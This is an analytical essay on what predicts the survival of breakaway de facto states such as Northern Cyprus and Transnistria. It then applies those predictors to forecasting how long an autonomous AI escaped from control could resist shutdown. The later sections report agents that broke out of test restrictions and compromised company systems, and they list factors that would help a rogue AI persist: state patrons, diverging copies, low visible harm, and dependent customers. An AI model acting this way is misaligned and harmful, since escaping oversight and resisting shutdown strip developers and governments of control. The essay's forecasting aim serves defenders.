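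Some 160,000 or more Greek Cypriots fled south, and more than 40,000 Turkish Cypriots later moved north. UN soldiers have patrolled the line between the two sides ever since, and violence there has killed very few people. Turkey is about 65 kilometres away and keeps tens of thousands of soldiers on the island. Cyprus cannot defeat them, and Turkey has had little reason to advance further.

Profit explains much less of the stalemate in Cyprus than of the one in Transnistria. Almost nobody could cross the dividing line until 2003, so smuggling never joined the two economies as it did in Georgia. Refugees on both sides had lost homes and land, and many Greek Cypriots wanted theirs back. The conflict stayed frozen mainly because Turkish troops made war hopeless and neither community trusted the other's promises.

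### Why the Annan Plan failed

In 2004 the north and south of Cyprus voted separately on a UN reunification plan. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had overseen the talks and settled the last disputed points himself. The plan would have replaced the Republic of Cyprus with a federation of two largely self-governing states. Turkish Cypriot territory would have shrunk from about 36% of the island to about 29%, which would have let more than 80,000 Greek Cypriots return to areas under Greek Cypriot rule.

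The plan needed a majority in both communities. On 24 April, 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it, but 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it.

Turkish Cypriots had a lot to gain. They were much poorer than Greek Cypriots and had recently been through a banking crisis, and if both sides had voted yes, they would have joined the EU a week later. Their veteran leader, Rauf Denktaş, opposed the plan. But Turkey's new government supported it, largely because it wanted Turkey to join the EU, so Denktaş could not rely on his patron to block a deal.

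Greek Cypriots had much less reason to accept. The EU had decided in 1999 that Cyprus could join without a settlement, so voters knew that rejecting the plan would not prevent membership. Cyprus joined on 1 May 2004. Many also objected that most settlers from Turkey could stay, that only some refugees could return to their homes, and that the south might have to pay much of the cost. President Tassos Papadopoulos urged voters in a televised speech to reject the plan.

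Greek Cypriots also faced a commitment problem. The new federation would have replaced their recognised state at once, while Turkey handed over land in stages over three and a half years and withdrew its troops even more slowly. Turkey could have kept 6,000 soldiers on the island until 2011 and 3,000 until 2018, unless it joined the EU first. It would also have kept its 1960 treaty right to intervene, which it had used to justify the 1974 invasion. If Turkey had stopped halfway, Greek Cypriots would have had no easy way to recover their old state. Three days before the vote, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have strengthened the UN's role in enforcing the deal.

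Supporters of the plan replied that Greek Cypriots were unlikely to get a better one, and so far they have largely been right. The north has returned none of the land it would have given up under the plan, and more settlers have arrived. The next serious attempt, in 2017, broke down over the same questions of Turkish troops and the right to intervene.

The EU had promised to end the Turkish Cypriots' isolation, but Cyprus blocked a proposal for direct trade with the north after becoming a member. Greek Cypriots, who had voted against reunification, joined the EU's single market without the Turkish Cypriots, who had voted for it.

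EU officials have suggested that Moldova could also join before settling its conflict. Its accession talks might finish in early 2028, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan deputy PM for European integration says Moldova might conclude EU accession*. Joining before a settlement would reduce Moldova's need to compromise, as it did for the Greek Cypriots. But Transnistria already sells most of its exports to the EU under Moldova's trade agreement, and Russia cannot easily reach it, so its leaders would probably find it harder than Northern Cyprus has to hold out against a parent state inside the EU.

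## What predicts how long a de facto state lasts

Northern Cyprus and Transnistria have lasted for decades although their parent states want them back, and each has a patron whose soldiers make an attack too risky. Somaliland has no patron but has lasted about as long as Transnistria. Nagorno-Karabakh had a patron and Russian peacekeepers but still fell within a day. No single condition separates the de facto states that last from those that don't, so political scientists have looked for combinations of conditions, some by comparing cases and others with statistical models.

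### Kolstø's five sustaining factors

Kolstø proposed in 2006 that five things sustain de facto states: nation-building, a militarised society, a weak parent state, a patron, and half-hearted international involvement. He argued that good administration could not explain their survival, because most of them govern badly. He was disagreeing with Charles King, who thought the post-Soviet cases had become surprisingly strong states.

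Nation-building means persuading residents that they belong together and apart from the parent state. A recent war helps because it creates martyrs and a common enemy. Transnistria published a memorial book with the names and photographs of all 457 of its dead from 1992. Expulsions also help because they remove many people loyal to the parent state. Georgians made up 45% of Abkhazia's population in 1989 and Abkhazians 18%, but most of the Georgians fled during the war of 1992–93. Transnistria's leaders built an identity without expulsions, basing it on the Russian language and Soviet nostalgia, and many of the region's ethnic Moldovans came to share it.

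De facto states have small armies, but they are large relative to their populations. Kolstø cites an estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 soldiers in Nagorno-Karabakh, or at least one for every ten residents. Maintaining such an army leaves little money for schools and hospitals and gives commanders political power. Samvel Babayan, a hero of Nagorno-Karabakh's first war, became defence minister and used the post to enrich himself until his arrest in 2000.

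Kolstø considers the weakness of parent states the main reason why so many de facto states arose in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. In 1992, Georgia was fighting both separatists and a civil war among Georgians. A parent state in that condition cannot reconquer territory and has little to offer residents of the de facto state who are tired of their own leaders.

A patron helps a de facto state survive, much as international recognition helps a weak but recognised state. Kolstø thought most de facto states would be far less likely to survive if their patrons withdrew, but he also warned against treating these states as puppets. In 1993, for example, Transnistria's leaders openly backed the opponents of Boris Yeltsin, the president of their patron, Russia.

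Finally, foreign governments stop the fighting without doing enough to settle the dispute. Their mediators keep talks going for years, and their peacekeepers hold a ceasefire line that suits the separatists.

This list describes what surviving de facto states have in common, but some of those that fell shared these features. Serb Krajina had memories of war, a large army for its size, a patron and UN troops. But between 1992 and 1995, Croatia built an army and Serbia lost interest. Nagorno-Karabakh went through the same two changes more slowly. Nation-building and militarisation may explain why people stay and fight, but they do little to distinguish the territories that survived from those that fell.

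### How a competing-risks model works

Florea's 2017 article on survival tested several possible causes at once, across all 34 de facto states from 1945 to 2011. A de facto state can end by force, by agreement or by becoming a state. Because any one of these endings rules out the others, a competing-risks model estimates a separate hazard rate for each. At each point in time, it compares the de facto states that ended in a particular way with those that still existed and could have ended that way.

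Florea found that:

- outside military aid lowered the chances of both negotiated reintegration and statehood
- state building, meaning courts, taxes, schools and other institutions, made negotiated reintegration less likely and statehood more likely
- a larger number of veto players in the parent state made negotiated reintegration more likely and statehood less likely
- recognition by other states was the only factor linked to a lower risk of forcible reintegration.

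Models of this kind express results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a factor makes no difference, 0.5 means that it halves the hazard, and 2 means that it doubles it. The ratio applies to each one-unit increase in the factor, so the effects multiply. If each of Florea's five types of military aid had a hazard ratio of 0.5 for negotiated reintegration, an entity receiving three types would face an eighth of the hazard of one receiving none.

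Florea also let the effects change as a de facto state ages, so one ratio cannot describe a factor's whole effect. As an invented example, suppose the ratio for military aid is 0.25 × t^0.2, where t is the entity's age in months. The ratio would be 0.25 after one month, 0.47 after two years and 0.80 after 345 months, the median lifespan in Florea's data. A results table showing only 0.25 would greatly overstate aid's effect for nearly every entity in the data.

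Blocking one kind of ending also leaves a de facto state exposed to the others for longer. The next table is based on the average rates in Florea's data and the assumption that aid halves the hazards of negotiated reintegration and statehood but doesn't change the hazard of an ending by force.

| Outcome after 30 years | Average rates | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Forcible reintegration | 17% | 19% |
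| Negotiated reintegration | 17% | 9% |
| Statehood | 11% | 6% |
| Still alive | 54% | 66% |

In this example, aid makes survival more likely but also slightly raises the chance of a violent end. The yearly risk from the parent state's army is the same in both columns, but with aid, more entities remain exposed to it.

### Do the findings fit the cases?

The result on veto players and statehood fits the cases of Bougainville, Eritrea and South Sudan well. Papua New Guinea needed the support of 75% of its parliament to let Bougainville go, and did not come close. The governments that released Eritrea and South Sudan answered to far fewer people. The result on negotiated reintegration is harder to match to cases. A government that needs many people's consent may find it difficult to cancel an autonomy law, which would make its promises more believable. But in Indonesia the deal with Aceh became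 possible after the president had removed some of the deal's likely opponents, and in Sri Lanka a hostile president helped wreck the 2003 talks.

As King argued, state building gives separatist leaders more to lose from a compromise. It can also make a claim to statehood more convincing. Eritrea fits this, but Taiwan and Somaliland have built extensive state institutions and remain outside the UN. In the model, state building was not associated with a lower risk of forcible reintegration. This is consistent with Vartanyan's conclusion, written for the De Facto States Research Unit, that good government did nothing to save Nagorno-Karabakh.

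In Florea's model, military aid was not linked to a lower risk of forcible reintegration. This is surprising because Caspersen and Gueudet write that nearly all breakaway territories owe their survival to a powerful patron, and military support is the most important thing a patron provides.

The way aid is measured probably explains part of this. Counting the types of aid a patron provides doesn't show whether it would send its own army. Serbia, for example, armed Krajina but did not fight for it. Patrons also tend to send more help to clients in danger, which can make useful aid look ineffective.

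Recognition may look more protective than it is. Five states recognised Biafra, and it still lost. Turkey recognised Northern Cyprus in 1983, nine years after its army had taken the north, and Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia just after defeating Georgia. In all three cases, the patron's army was in place before recognition. A patron that breaks with the rest of the world to recognise its client sends a clear signal, as *Does recognition matter?* (2024) points out, and backing down would be embarrassing. But the patron's soldiers probably do more than the signal to prevent an attack.

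### Too few endings, and causes that are hard to separate

The model's biggest weakness is its small number of cases. It uses up to eight variables to explain six endings by force, six by agreement and four by statehood. With eight variables, there is less than one event per variable for each type of ending, while a common rule of thumb is about ten.

With only four new states, an apparent predictor could easily be due to chance. Suppose half of all state-years have a feature that makes no difference to statehood. The probability that all four new states come from the same half is one in eight. With eight such features, unrelated to one another, there is a 66% chance that at least one will look like a perfect predictor. Two of the four cases, Kosovo and East Timor, are also doubtful.

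The model includes no direct measure of the parent state's military strength, even though that strength changed sharply before Croatia, Sri Lanka and Azerbaijan attacked. If recognised entities face weaker parent states, the model will overestimate how much recognition protects them.

Some of the supposed causes of survival may also be effects of it. A government that has lasted 20 years has had time to build courts and gain recognition from other states. In the later paper on rebel governance, which covers 1945 to 2016, Florea argues that separatist leaders invest in institutions when they expect to stay in control for a long time. If so, state building is partly a sign that a territory already looked secure.

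The same paper finds that separatists build more institutions when they receive substantial military aid, when peacekeepers are present and when there is no fighting. They build fewer when they control resources that are easy to loot. Military aid could therefore affect a territory's fate partly by paying for its institutions. A model that holds institutions constant when estimating the effect of aid excludes this indirect effect.

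The model is defensible because it includes the entities that disappeared as well as the survivors and treats their different endings separately, which studies of a few famous cases rarely do. Its sample is small, but the data already cover every case that met the definition. Researchers usually answer doubts about a small sample by estimating a model again with other variables, codings or statistical methods. Results that keep their direction through these checks do not depend on one arbitrary choice, but they could still be coincidence, because every check uses the same 16 endings.

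Endings after 2011 are a better test because Florea could not have used them to build the model. No UN member had recognized Nagorno-Karabakh before Azerbaijan retook it by force, which is consistent with the model, but this is only one case. The annexation of Donetsk and Luhansk does not fit any of the model's three outcomes.

For these reasons, the directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes. The link between state building and fewer negotiated returns has a plausible mechanism and some support from the cases. The result on recognition needs more caution, and the model can't support a precise estimate of a particular territory's chance of survival.

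### What great powers add

Recognition depends more on the interests of powerful states than on how well a territory governs itself, according to the political scientist Bridget Coggins. She tested this in *Friends in High Places* (2011) with data on secessionist movements and great-power recognition from 1931 to 2000.

Governments are more likely to support a new state that would weaken an enemy or strengthen a friend. They are less likely to if they have separatists of their own, which has been a concern especially for Russia and China. They also watch one another, because a government that recognises a new state alone may harm its diplomatic relations. Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, concludes that the strongest states decide the outcome when they agree, and that it depends on politics inside the disputed country only when they are divided.

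Coggins reports that about two-thirds of the movements that demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually got it, but only four of Florea's 34 de facto states did. Many of the successful movements in Coggins's count never spent years as de facto states, because their governments let them go. Florea's list covers those that were refused independence and then held out for at least two years, so its figure is the better guide to an existing de facto state's chances of independence.

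Ryan Griffiths, who co-wrote the study of what UN membership is worth, raised a related objection in a 2015 review on the USC US-China Institute website. In most of Coggins's successful cases, the parent state had permitted independence before other governments recognized the new state. Griffiths calls this the parent state's informal veto and says it is arguably the main barrier to recognition. He also wanted Coggins to say more about the Security Council's role in admitting new UN members.

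Both explanations can apply in sequence, as in Sudan, where foreign pressure helped to win the government's consent to South Sudan's independence, which made recognition easy. Kosovo has strong foreign backing but lacks Serbia's consent, and many countries still do not recognise it. Consent is not always enough either. When South Africa's apartheid government declared several black "homelands" independent, no other country recognised them, because the arrangement served to strip black South Africans of their citizenship.

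Great-power politics also affects which de facto states disappear. Mylonas argues that many vanished because they had no outside support or because their parent state had overwhelming support. Biafra and the Tamil Tigers' de facto state fit both descriptions fairly well.

### The cases compared

The table shows conditions in the main cases when each de facto state ended or, if it survives, in late 2026. "Consent" means the parent state's agreement to independence.

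| Territory | Patron's support | Parent state's strength | Outside tolerance of force | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biafra | Irregular French arms | Much greater | High | No | Force |
| Krajina, around Knin | Serbia would not fight | Much greater | High | No | Force |
| Tamil Eelam | None | Much greater | High | No | Force |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Armenia and Russia stood aside | Much greater | High | No | Force |
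| Eastern Slavonia | Serbia agreed to its return | Much greater | Untested | No | Agreement |
| Aceh | None | Greater | Lower after the tsunami | No | Agreement |
| North-east Syria | United States wanted a merger | Greater | High | No | Agreement under attack |
| Eritrea | None | Collapsed | Untested | Yes | Statehood |
| South Sudan | American diplomatic pressure | Richer, but no victory | Low | Yes | Statehood |
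| Kosovo | NATO troops | Serbia forced out | Low | No | Partial recognition |
| Somaliland | None | Still weak | Untested | No | Survives |
| Transnistria | Russian troops, less money | Weak army, growing economic leverage | Untested | No | Survives |
| Northern Cyprus | Large Turkish army | No match for Turkey | Untested | No | Survives |
| South Ossetia | Russian troops and money | No match for Russia | Low | No | Probably absorbed |

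All four territories that fell by force faced a parent state that had grown much stronger. None had a patron both willing and able to fight for it at the end, and foreign governments did little to stop the attacks. Neither a patron's willingness to fight nor the presence of foreign troops was enough to protect Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia fought in 2020 and lost, and the Russian troops stationed there did not resist the 2023 attack.

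Aceh is an exception to this pattern. Its rebels had no patron, the Indonesian army had been winning, and other countries had not stopped its 2003 offensive, yet the war ended in a negotiated settlement. When the three conditions hold, a parent state can use force successfully, but it may still prefer to negotiate, as Indonesia's new leaders did.

A de facto state can survive for a long time without a patron, as Somaliland has and as Eritrea and the Tamil Tigers did. A patron matters most when the parent state is strong. Kolstø gives the example of Taiwan, which he thinks China would overrun without US protection.

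A patron may also absorb the de facto state it supports. *Does recognition matter?* identifies eight clear-cut de facto states at the end of 2020, seven of which had patrons. By December 2026, Azerbaijan had retaken one of the seven, and Russia had annexed two and probably absorbed South Ossetia as well. Abkhazia, Transnistria and Northern Cyprus remained. At the long-run average of about 2% a year, only about one of the seven would have ended in six years. Russia caused most of the additional endings, so the high rate mainly reflects the choices of one unusually aggressive patron. Abkhazia has kept more distance from Russia. Its government's objections kept a plan for shared defence infrastructure under Russian command out of a 2014 treaty.

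Division among separatists predicts how long a de facto state lasts less reliably than the stories of Krajina and Karuna suggest. South Sudan's rebels split badly in 1991 and still reached independence, and two Eritrean movements fought each other before one won. Nagorno-Karabakh was much more united but fell. Florea's paper on rebel governance found no sign that fragmented movements built fewer institutions than unified ones.

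An earlier defeat is a better warning that a de facto state will fall. Gleditsch reports that in Lemke's data, defeat raises the risk that a territorial group will disappear. Krajina lost western Slavonia three months before Operation Storm. The Tigers lost the east about two years before their final defeat, and Nagorno-Karabakh lost most of its land nearly three years before it surrendered. These losses weakened the separatists and showed whether a patron would step in, which is otherwise very hard to judge in advance.

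The table is limited by hindsight, because it is easy to say afterwards that a patron would not have fought or that foreign governments would tolerate an attack. Military budgets, lost territory and a patron's response to small attacks can be observed beforehand, so they are safer evidence for a forecast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2006, Kolstø ranked four possible endings from most to least likely: a federal settlement, reabsorption into the parent state, independence and absorption by the patron. Nine of the entities he discussed still existed, not counting Chechnya, which Russia had largely retaken.

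| Kolstø's ranking, most likely first | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal settlement | None |
| Reabsorption into the parent state | Tamil Eelam and Nagorno-Karabakh |
| Recognised independence | Kosovo, in part |
| Absorption by the patron | South Ossetia, probably |
| None of these yet | Transnistria, Abkhazia, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland and Taiwan |

The forecast had no deadline, so a federal settlement in Cyprus or Moldova could still improve its score. But after 20 years, none of the nine has ended in the way he considered most likely. Mindanao, which was not on his list, did return under an autonomy agreement. The average hazard rate would have better predicted how many would end. It implies about three endings among nine entities in 20 years, and there were two to four, depending on how one counts Kosovo and South Ossetia.

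Kolstø did better at explaining what could change the odds. He wrote that reabsorption would become more likely if a parent state consolidated itself and won support from strong international actors. This fits Sri Lanka in 2009 well and Azerbaijan in 2023 fairly closely. He also saw that a federal settlement would need outside pressure on both the patron and the local parties, and such pressure has been rare. His main error was probably judging each ending by how many people it would leave dissatisfied. Even a settlement that most people could accept needs leaders on both sides who prefer it to waiting and trust each other to keep it.

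In 2019 Mylonas expected a patron to be less likely to annex its client where it wanted a buffer or a way to unsettle a rival, as in Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. None of the three has been formally annexed, though South Ossetia has lost most of what independence it had. He thought annexation would be more tempting where the parent state might become strong enough to retake the land. Russia annexed Donetsk and Luhansk in 2022, while Ukraine was fighting to retake them. He also suggested that Kosovo was a likely candidate for UN membership, but it has not become a member.

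In *The Durability of Parastates* (February 2020), Rossi expected de facto states to endure for the foreseeable future unless the parent state gained decisive diplomatic and military leverage. Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh seven months later, and in September 2023 it ended the region's self-government, which had lasted more than 30 years according to *The Nagorno-Karabakh Wars Are Over, but Their Fallout Will Be Lasting* (World Politics Review, 2023).

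Rossi's forecast was right about most of the older de facto states, and its condition about the parent state's leverage covers Nagorno-Karabakh. But that condition also makes the forecast hard to disprove, because any successful attack can count as evidence that the parent state had enough leverage. The condition also doesn't cover Donetsk and Luhansk, which Russia annexed while Ukraine was fighting to get them back.

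A more useful forecast in early 2020 would have been based on which parent states were already close to having that leverage. Azerbaijan's military advantage over Armenia was already clear from their budgets, while Moldova and Cyprus had no comparable advantage over Russia or Turkey. That comparison could not have predicted when the war would start, but it would have ranked Nagorno-Karabakh well above Transnistria and Northern Cyprus in risk of attack.

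## What these predictors imply for an autonomous AI's survival

Like Rossi in 2020, people who study loss of control over AI want to know how long something can last when stronger opponents want it gone. In their case it is an autonomous AI, which here means a system that keeps running outside authorised control while others try to stop it. Its opponents would be its developer and governments.

A forecaster should measure an autonomous AI's survival from the day someone first tries to stop it. The length of any earlier period, when nobody has noticed the system, depends more on how well people monitor AI than on how well the system withstands attempts to stop it. Survival should count as over when no copy is running outside authorised control. A copy that sits on a disk without running resembles the Nagorno-Karabakh officials in exile. But anyone with enough computing power could restart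 it, so a forecaster might wait until no copy has run for six months before recording an end.

The ways de facto states end have rough equivalents for an autonomous AI. Opponents could shut the AI down by force, or it could return to its developer's control on agreed terms. A host could take control of it, as Russia has probably done with South Ossetia. That would end the AI's autonomy but might leave it just as dangerous. A government could also authorise it to keep running, which would be equivalent to recognition.

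Whether an autonomous AI survives is also a separate question from how much harm it does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases by both severity and persistence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a brief action could have lasting consequences, while a long-running process could stay within tight limits.

### No earlier forecast to build on

Nobody appears to have used rebels or de facto states as a reference class for this question, so there is no research against which to check the comparison made here. Other writers have used looser analogies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an escaped AI could copy the methods of rogue states such as North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. That analogy describes what an AI might do, but doesn't estimate how often such systems would fail.

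Exercises and written scenarios have mostly filled the gap. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the one closest to a rebel analogy, the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which RAND researchers ran four times. Participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A forum post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, recounts another exercise, in which players took a few months to shut down AI internationally. By then a copy of the rogue AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would win. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several fictional accounts of AIs copying themselves freely, but explicitly does not try to judge which is most plausible. These works help people think through a crisis, but their outcomes reflect what the players and writers already believed.

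### AI autonomy in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) concluded that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to make a loss of control possible. They failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and researchers had seen them persist only in certain laboratory settings. The report also noted that the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

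For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It found that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a very small unauthorised deployment. However, they could not have made one robust against a high-priority company effort to shut it down, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

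Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the UN General Assembly. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control.

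OpenAI's staff did not notice some of the agents' activity for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). People then stopped it. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can act without permission for weeks, but very little evidence about how long they could last against opponents who know about them. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that halting this incident does not guarantee that humans will keep control of more capable systems, though it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

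In an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months, at an increasing pace.

On this evidence, an AI as capable as the agents of early 2026 would probably not have lasted long against a determined developer. That judgement is nine months old, and it covers systems that began inside the developer's data centres, where the developer could cut the power.

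### A host as patron

An autonomous AI needs chips and electricity the way a de facto state needs land, and its patron would be a state or firm that knowingly supplied them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rogue AIs could ally with factions, organisations or states and play them off against one another, as the Spanish conquistadors did. A cloud company that unknowingly rents servers to an AI is not a patron, because it would probably stop once it found out.

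A host could fail to protect an AI because it is too weak, as Armenia was in Nagorno-Karabakh, or because it has lost interest, as Serbia had in Krajina. A court order could cut off a small company's electricity even if the company wanted to keep an AI running. A nuclear-armed government that wanted to keep one running could be very hard to overrule. Forecasters could watch how a host responds to the first takedown request, just as Serbia's weak response to the loss of western Slavonia was a warning for Krajina's leaders in Knin.

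Protection by a strong state probably transfers to AI better than any other predictor, because opponents hesitate to attack what such a state protects. The AI would also run the same risk as a de facto state, that its patron takes control of it. A government that gave a powerful system its chips would have a strong reason to do this, and might need only to change some passwords, which would be easier than what Russia had to do in South Ossetia.

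### The strength and unity of those trying to stop it

Croatia and Azerbaijan needed years to build up an advantage over the separatists, but an AI's opponents would start with one, since developers and governments control most of the world's advanced chips. It is less clear whether they could act together. Participants in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so Smith and colleagues stress that the attacker must be identified quickly. Separatists have rarely caused such confusion, because everyone knows who holds the territory.

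*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that existing defence planning has a gap because it deals with human enemies. Efforts to shut down an autonomous AI could also stall at borders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents working across many organisations with no central authority, where nobody could enforce a shutdown everywhere once copies had spread.

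Conflicts between smaller powers may also make an uncontrolled AI harder or costlier to detect and stop, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which presents this as its most speculative hypothesis. The history of de facto states gives it some support, because a government as embattled as Georgia's was in 1992 could hardly search its data centres.

Joint drills, response plans and agreements to share information would show how united the opposition was before any crisis. Florea's findings on veto players are less useful here, because they concern settlements and independence. In an AI emergency, people with a veto could block the shutdown, so having more of them might help the AI.

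### The cost of shutting it down

Shutting down an AI would do almost no harm if it ran on one rented server, but it could be catastrophic if the AI were spread across the world's computers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three extreme responses to a globally distributed AI that posed an imminent threat: high-altitude nuclear explosions to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to hunt down the rogue system. The first two would also disrupt hospitals, banks and food supplies. A government might accept that damage to prevent a massacre, but not to stop an AI that was quietly stealing computer time. An AI that did little visible damage might therefore last longer than a more aggressive one, for the same reason that Moldova has lived with Transnistria for three decades.

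Forecasters could estimate part of the harm a drastic shutdown would cause by testing how long hospitals and power companies can run without outside networks. Better backups would reduce that harm and make the threat of a shutdown more believable.

### Income, users and legal standing

An AI without a patron would need its own income, as the Tigers did. It would have to pay for computing, steal it or persuade someone to donate it. In AISI's tests from the third quarter of 2025, the best models did better at obtaining money and computing than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The tests used simplified environments, and even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could really replicate. Still, the result suggests that income alone would not have been enough for survival.

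An AI could gain defenders by providing useful services. If thousands of firms relied on it for bookkeeping, some would object to losing it. But working institutions did not save Nagorno-Karabakh, and customers would probably delay a shutdown rather than prevent it. Payment records, cloud bills and customer complaints would show how much firms depended on the AI.

Legal standing is the weakest part of the comparison, because it is unclear how much recognition alone protects even a de facto state. An AI's nearest equivalent might be a company that owned its servers and paid its bills, or a court order that forbade a shutdown while a case went on. Either could delay a shutdown in a country that obeys its courts. Some laws work against such an AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that California lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report.

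### Copies that diverge

Unlike a territory, software can copy itself elsewhere. *Artificial Id* (2026) observes that with replication, stopping one instance is no longer the same as stopping the whole process. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether "survival" means that one copy is still running or that the copies still work together.

Suppose there are 20 copies of an AI, each with a 5% chance of lasting two years. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If all 20 share a weakness and fail together, it is 5%. For real copies, the chance would lie between these figures. They would begin with the same flaws, so a defence that worked against one would often work against the rest.

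Copies that pursued different tasks and kept separate memories might lose those shared flaws, which would raise the chance that one survived. They might also compete for chips or inform on one another, as Karuna's men did in Sri Lanka. Division among separatists was a poor predictor of how long they lasted, so there is little reason to assume that disunity would destroy an AI. Investigators could compare captured copies to see how much they had diverged.

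### Why the estimate depends on the first two years

The predictors can help rank one AI's prospects against another's, but they do not give a probability. The historical hazard rate seems to offer one. Let p be the chance that an autonomous AI survives its first two years. If it then faced the same average risk as a de facto state, about 2.1% a year, its chance of lasting five years would be

p × (1 − 0.0205)^3 ≈ 0.94p

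The next table uses other rates. The first and third come from the uncertainty around Florea's 16 endings, and 8% is the rate among the few de facto states that arose after 2011.

| Yearly hazard after two years | Five-year survival if p = 0.1 | Five-year survival if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 9.6% | 48% |
| 2.1% | 9.4% | 47% |
| 3.3% | 9.0% | 45% |
| 8% | 7.8% | 39% |

Moving from the lowest rate to 3.3% lowers the answer by about 6%, while moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 multiplies it by five. The answer therefore depends mostly on p, which can't be estimated from Florea's data because every entity on the list had already lasted 24 months. Quoting "94% survival" for an AI that had just escaped would misapply a rate measured only among those survivors.

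### What "two years" means for software

The 24-month minimum suits governments, which need time to set up courts and collect taxes. Nobody knows the equivalent for an AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows nearly elevenfold in 24 months, and if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. An AI that could not improve itself would therefore face far more capable defenders after two years than at the start.

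It would also lose its advantage over software that anyone can download. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An escaped system might switch to a newer open model to keep up, but then it would be hard to say whether the original AI had survived.

If events move 12 times as fast for software, 24 months would become two, and the hazard would be 2.1% a month instead of 2.1% a year.

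| Speed of the clock | Equivalent of the two-year minimum | Five-year survival for an AI that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for de facto states | 24 months | 94% |
| 4 times as fast | 6 months | 69% |
| 12 times as fast | 2 months | 30% |

These speeds are invented, and p would differ between the rows because two months is easier to survive than 24. But the table shows that even the 94% figure is unreliable for software. If an AI used its early months to spread, its chance of survival might also improve with age much faster than a de facto state's does, and the true figure could be higher than any in the table.

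### Reference classes that include early failures

The obvious way to estimate p is to include short-lived secessions. In Nigeria, a Niger Delta republic lasted 12 days in 1966, and the Mid-West was an independent republic for about a day in September 1967. Southern Yemen seceded for about seven weeks in 1994. Azawad held its main towns for under three months, and Mahabad survived for about 11 months. With these five added to Florea's 34, the share that lasted at least two years is 34 of 39, or 87%.

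That is too high, because many obscure failures are missing. A p of 0.5 would require 34 early failures between 1945 and 2011, or one every two years, which seems quite possible. A p of 0.1 would require 306, or more than four a year, which is hard to believe of movements that really governed territory. For secessions, p is therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.87.

Lemke and Crabtree's data cover a broader set of 187 armed groups, with 1,942 yearly observations. Even if every group had ended by the close of the data, that would be 9.6% a year, and at that rate about 60% would survive five years. But these groups too had already taken territory from a government. An equivalent AI system would already have computing power that its opponents could not simply switch off, and most escape attempts might fail before that point.

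Terrorist groups need no territory, and more of them than de facto states end early. The political scientist David Rapoport estimated that nine in ten last less than a year, a figure that is often repeated. Brian Phillips later checked several datasets and found much lower shares, which varied widely with the definition of a group. So the early failure rate is very uncertain even for human organisations that scholars have studied for decades.

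Botnets, which are large sets of infected computers that criminals control remotely, are closer to the subject. Police and technology companies have spent years trying to shut them down. Six well-known ones fared as follows.

| Botnet | First takedown | Age at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariposa | December 2009 | 1 year | Ended, and Spanish police arrested its operators |
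| Rustock | March 2011 | About 5 years | Never came back |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | Under 1 year | Kept returning until its operator's arrest in April 2017 |
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014 | Nearly 3 years | Left only small offshoots |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | 4 years | Ran for another 16 months |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Over 6 years | Returned after 10 months and went quiet in spring 2023 |

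Two of the six, Kelihos and Emotet, were still working for their operators two years after the first takedown, which gives p = 0.33. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 4% to 78%. Only Kelihos lasted five years, so half of the two-year survivors were gone by then, compared with about 6% of de facto states at the historical rate. Two cases are weak evidence that a survival probability of 0.94 is too high for software.

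These six are also famous because they were large and successful, so p is probably lower for a typical botnet. But police may not pursue most small ones, and nobody knows how many of those die out on their own.

Botnets had human operators who rebuilt them after a takedown, and arresting those operators could end a botnet. An autonomous AI could rebuild itself, and there would be nobody to arrest. But a capable AI needs expensive chips that relatively few companies own, while a botnet can run on ordinary office computers. Defenders could watch those companies much more easily than they could clean millions of home computers, and could tighten controls on chip sales and rentals over time.

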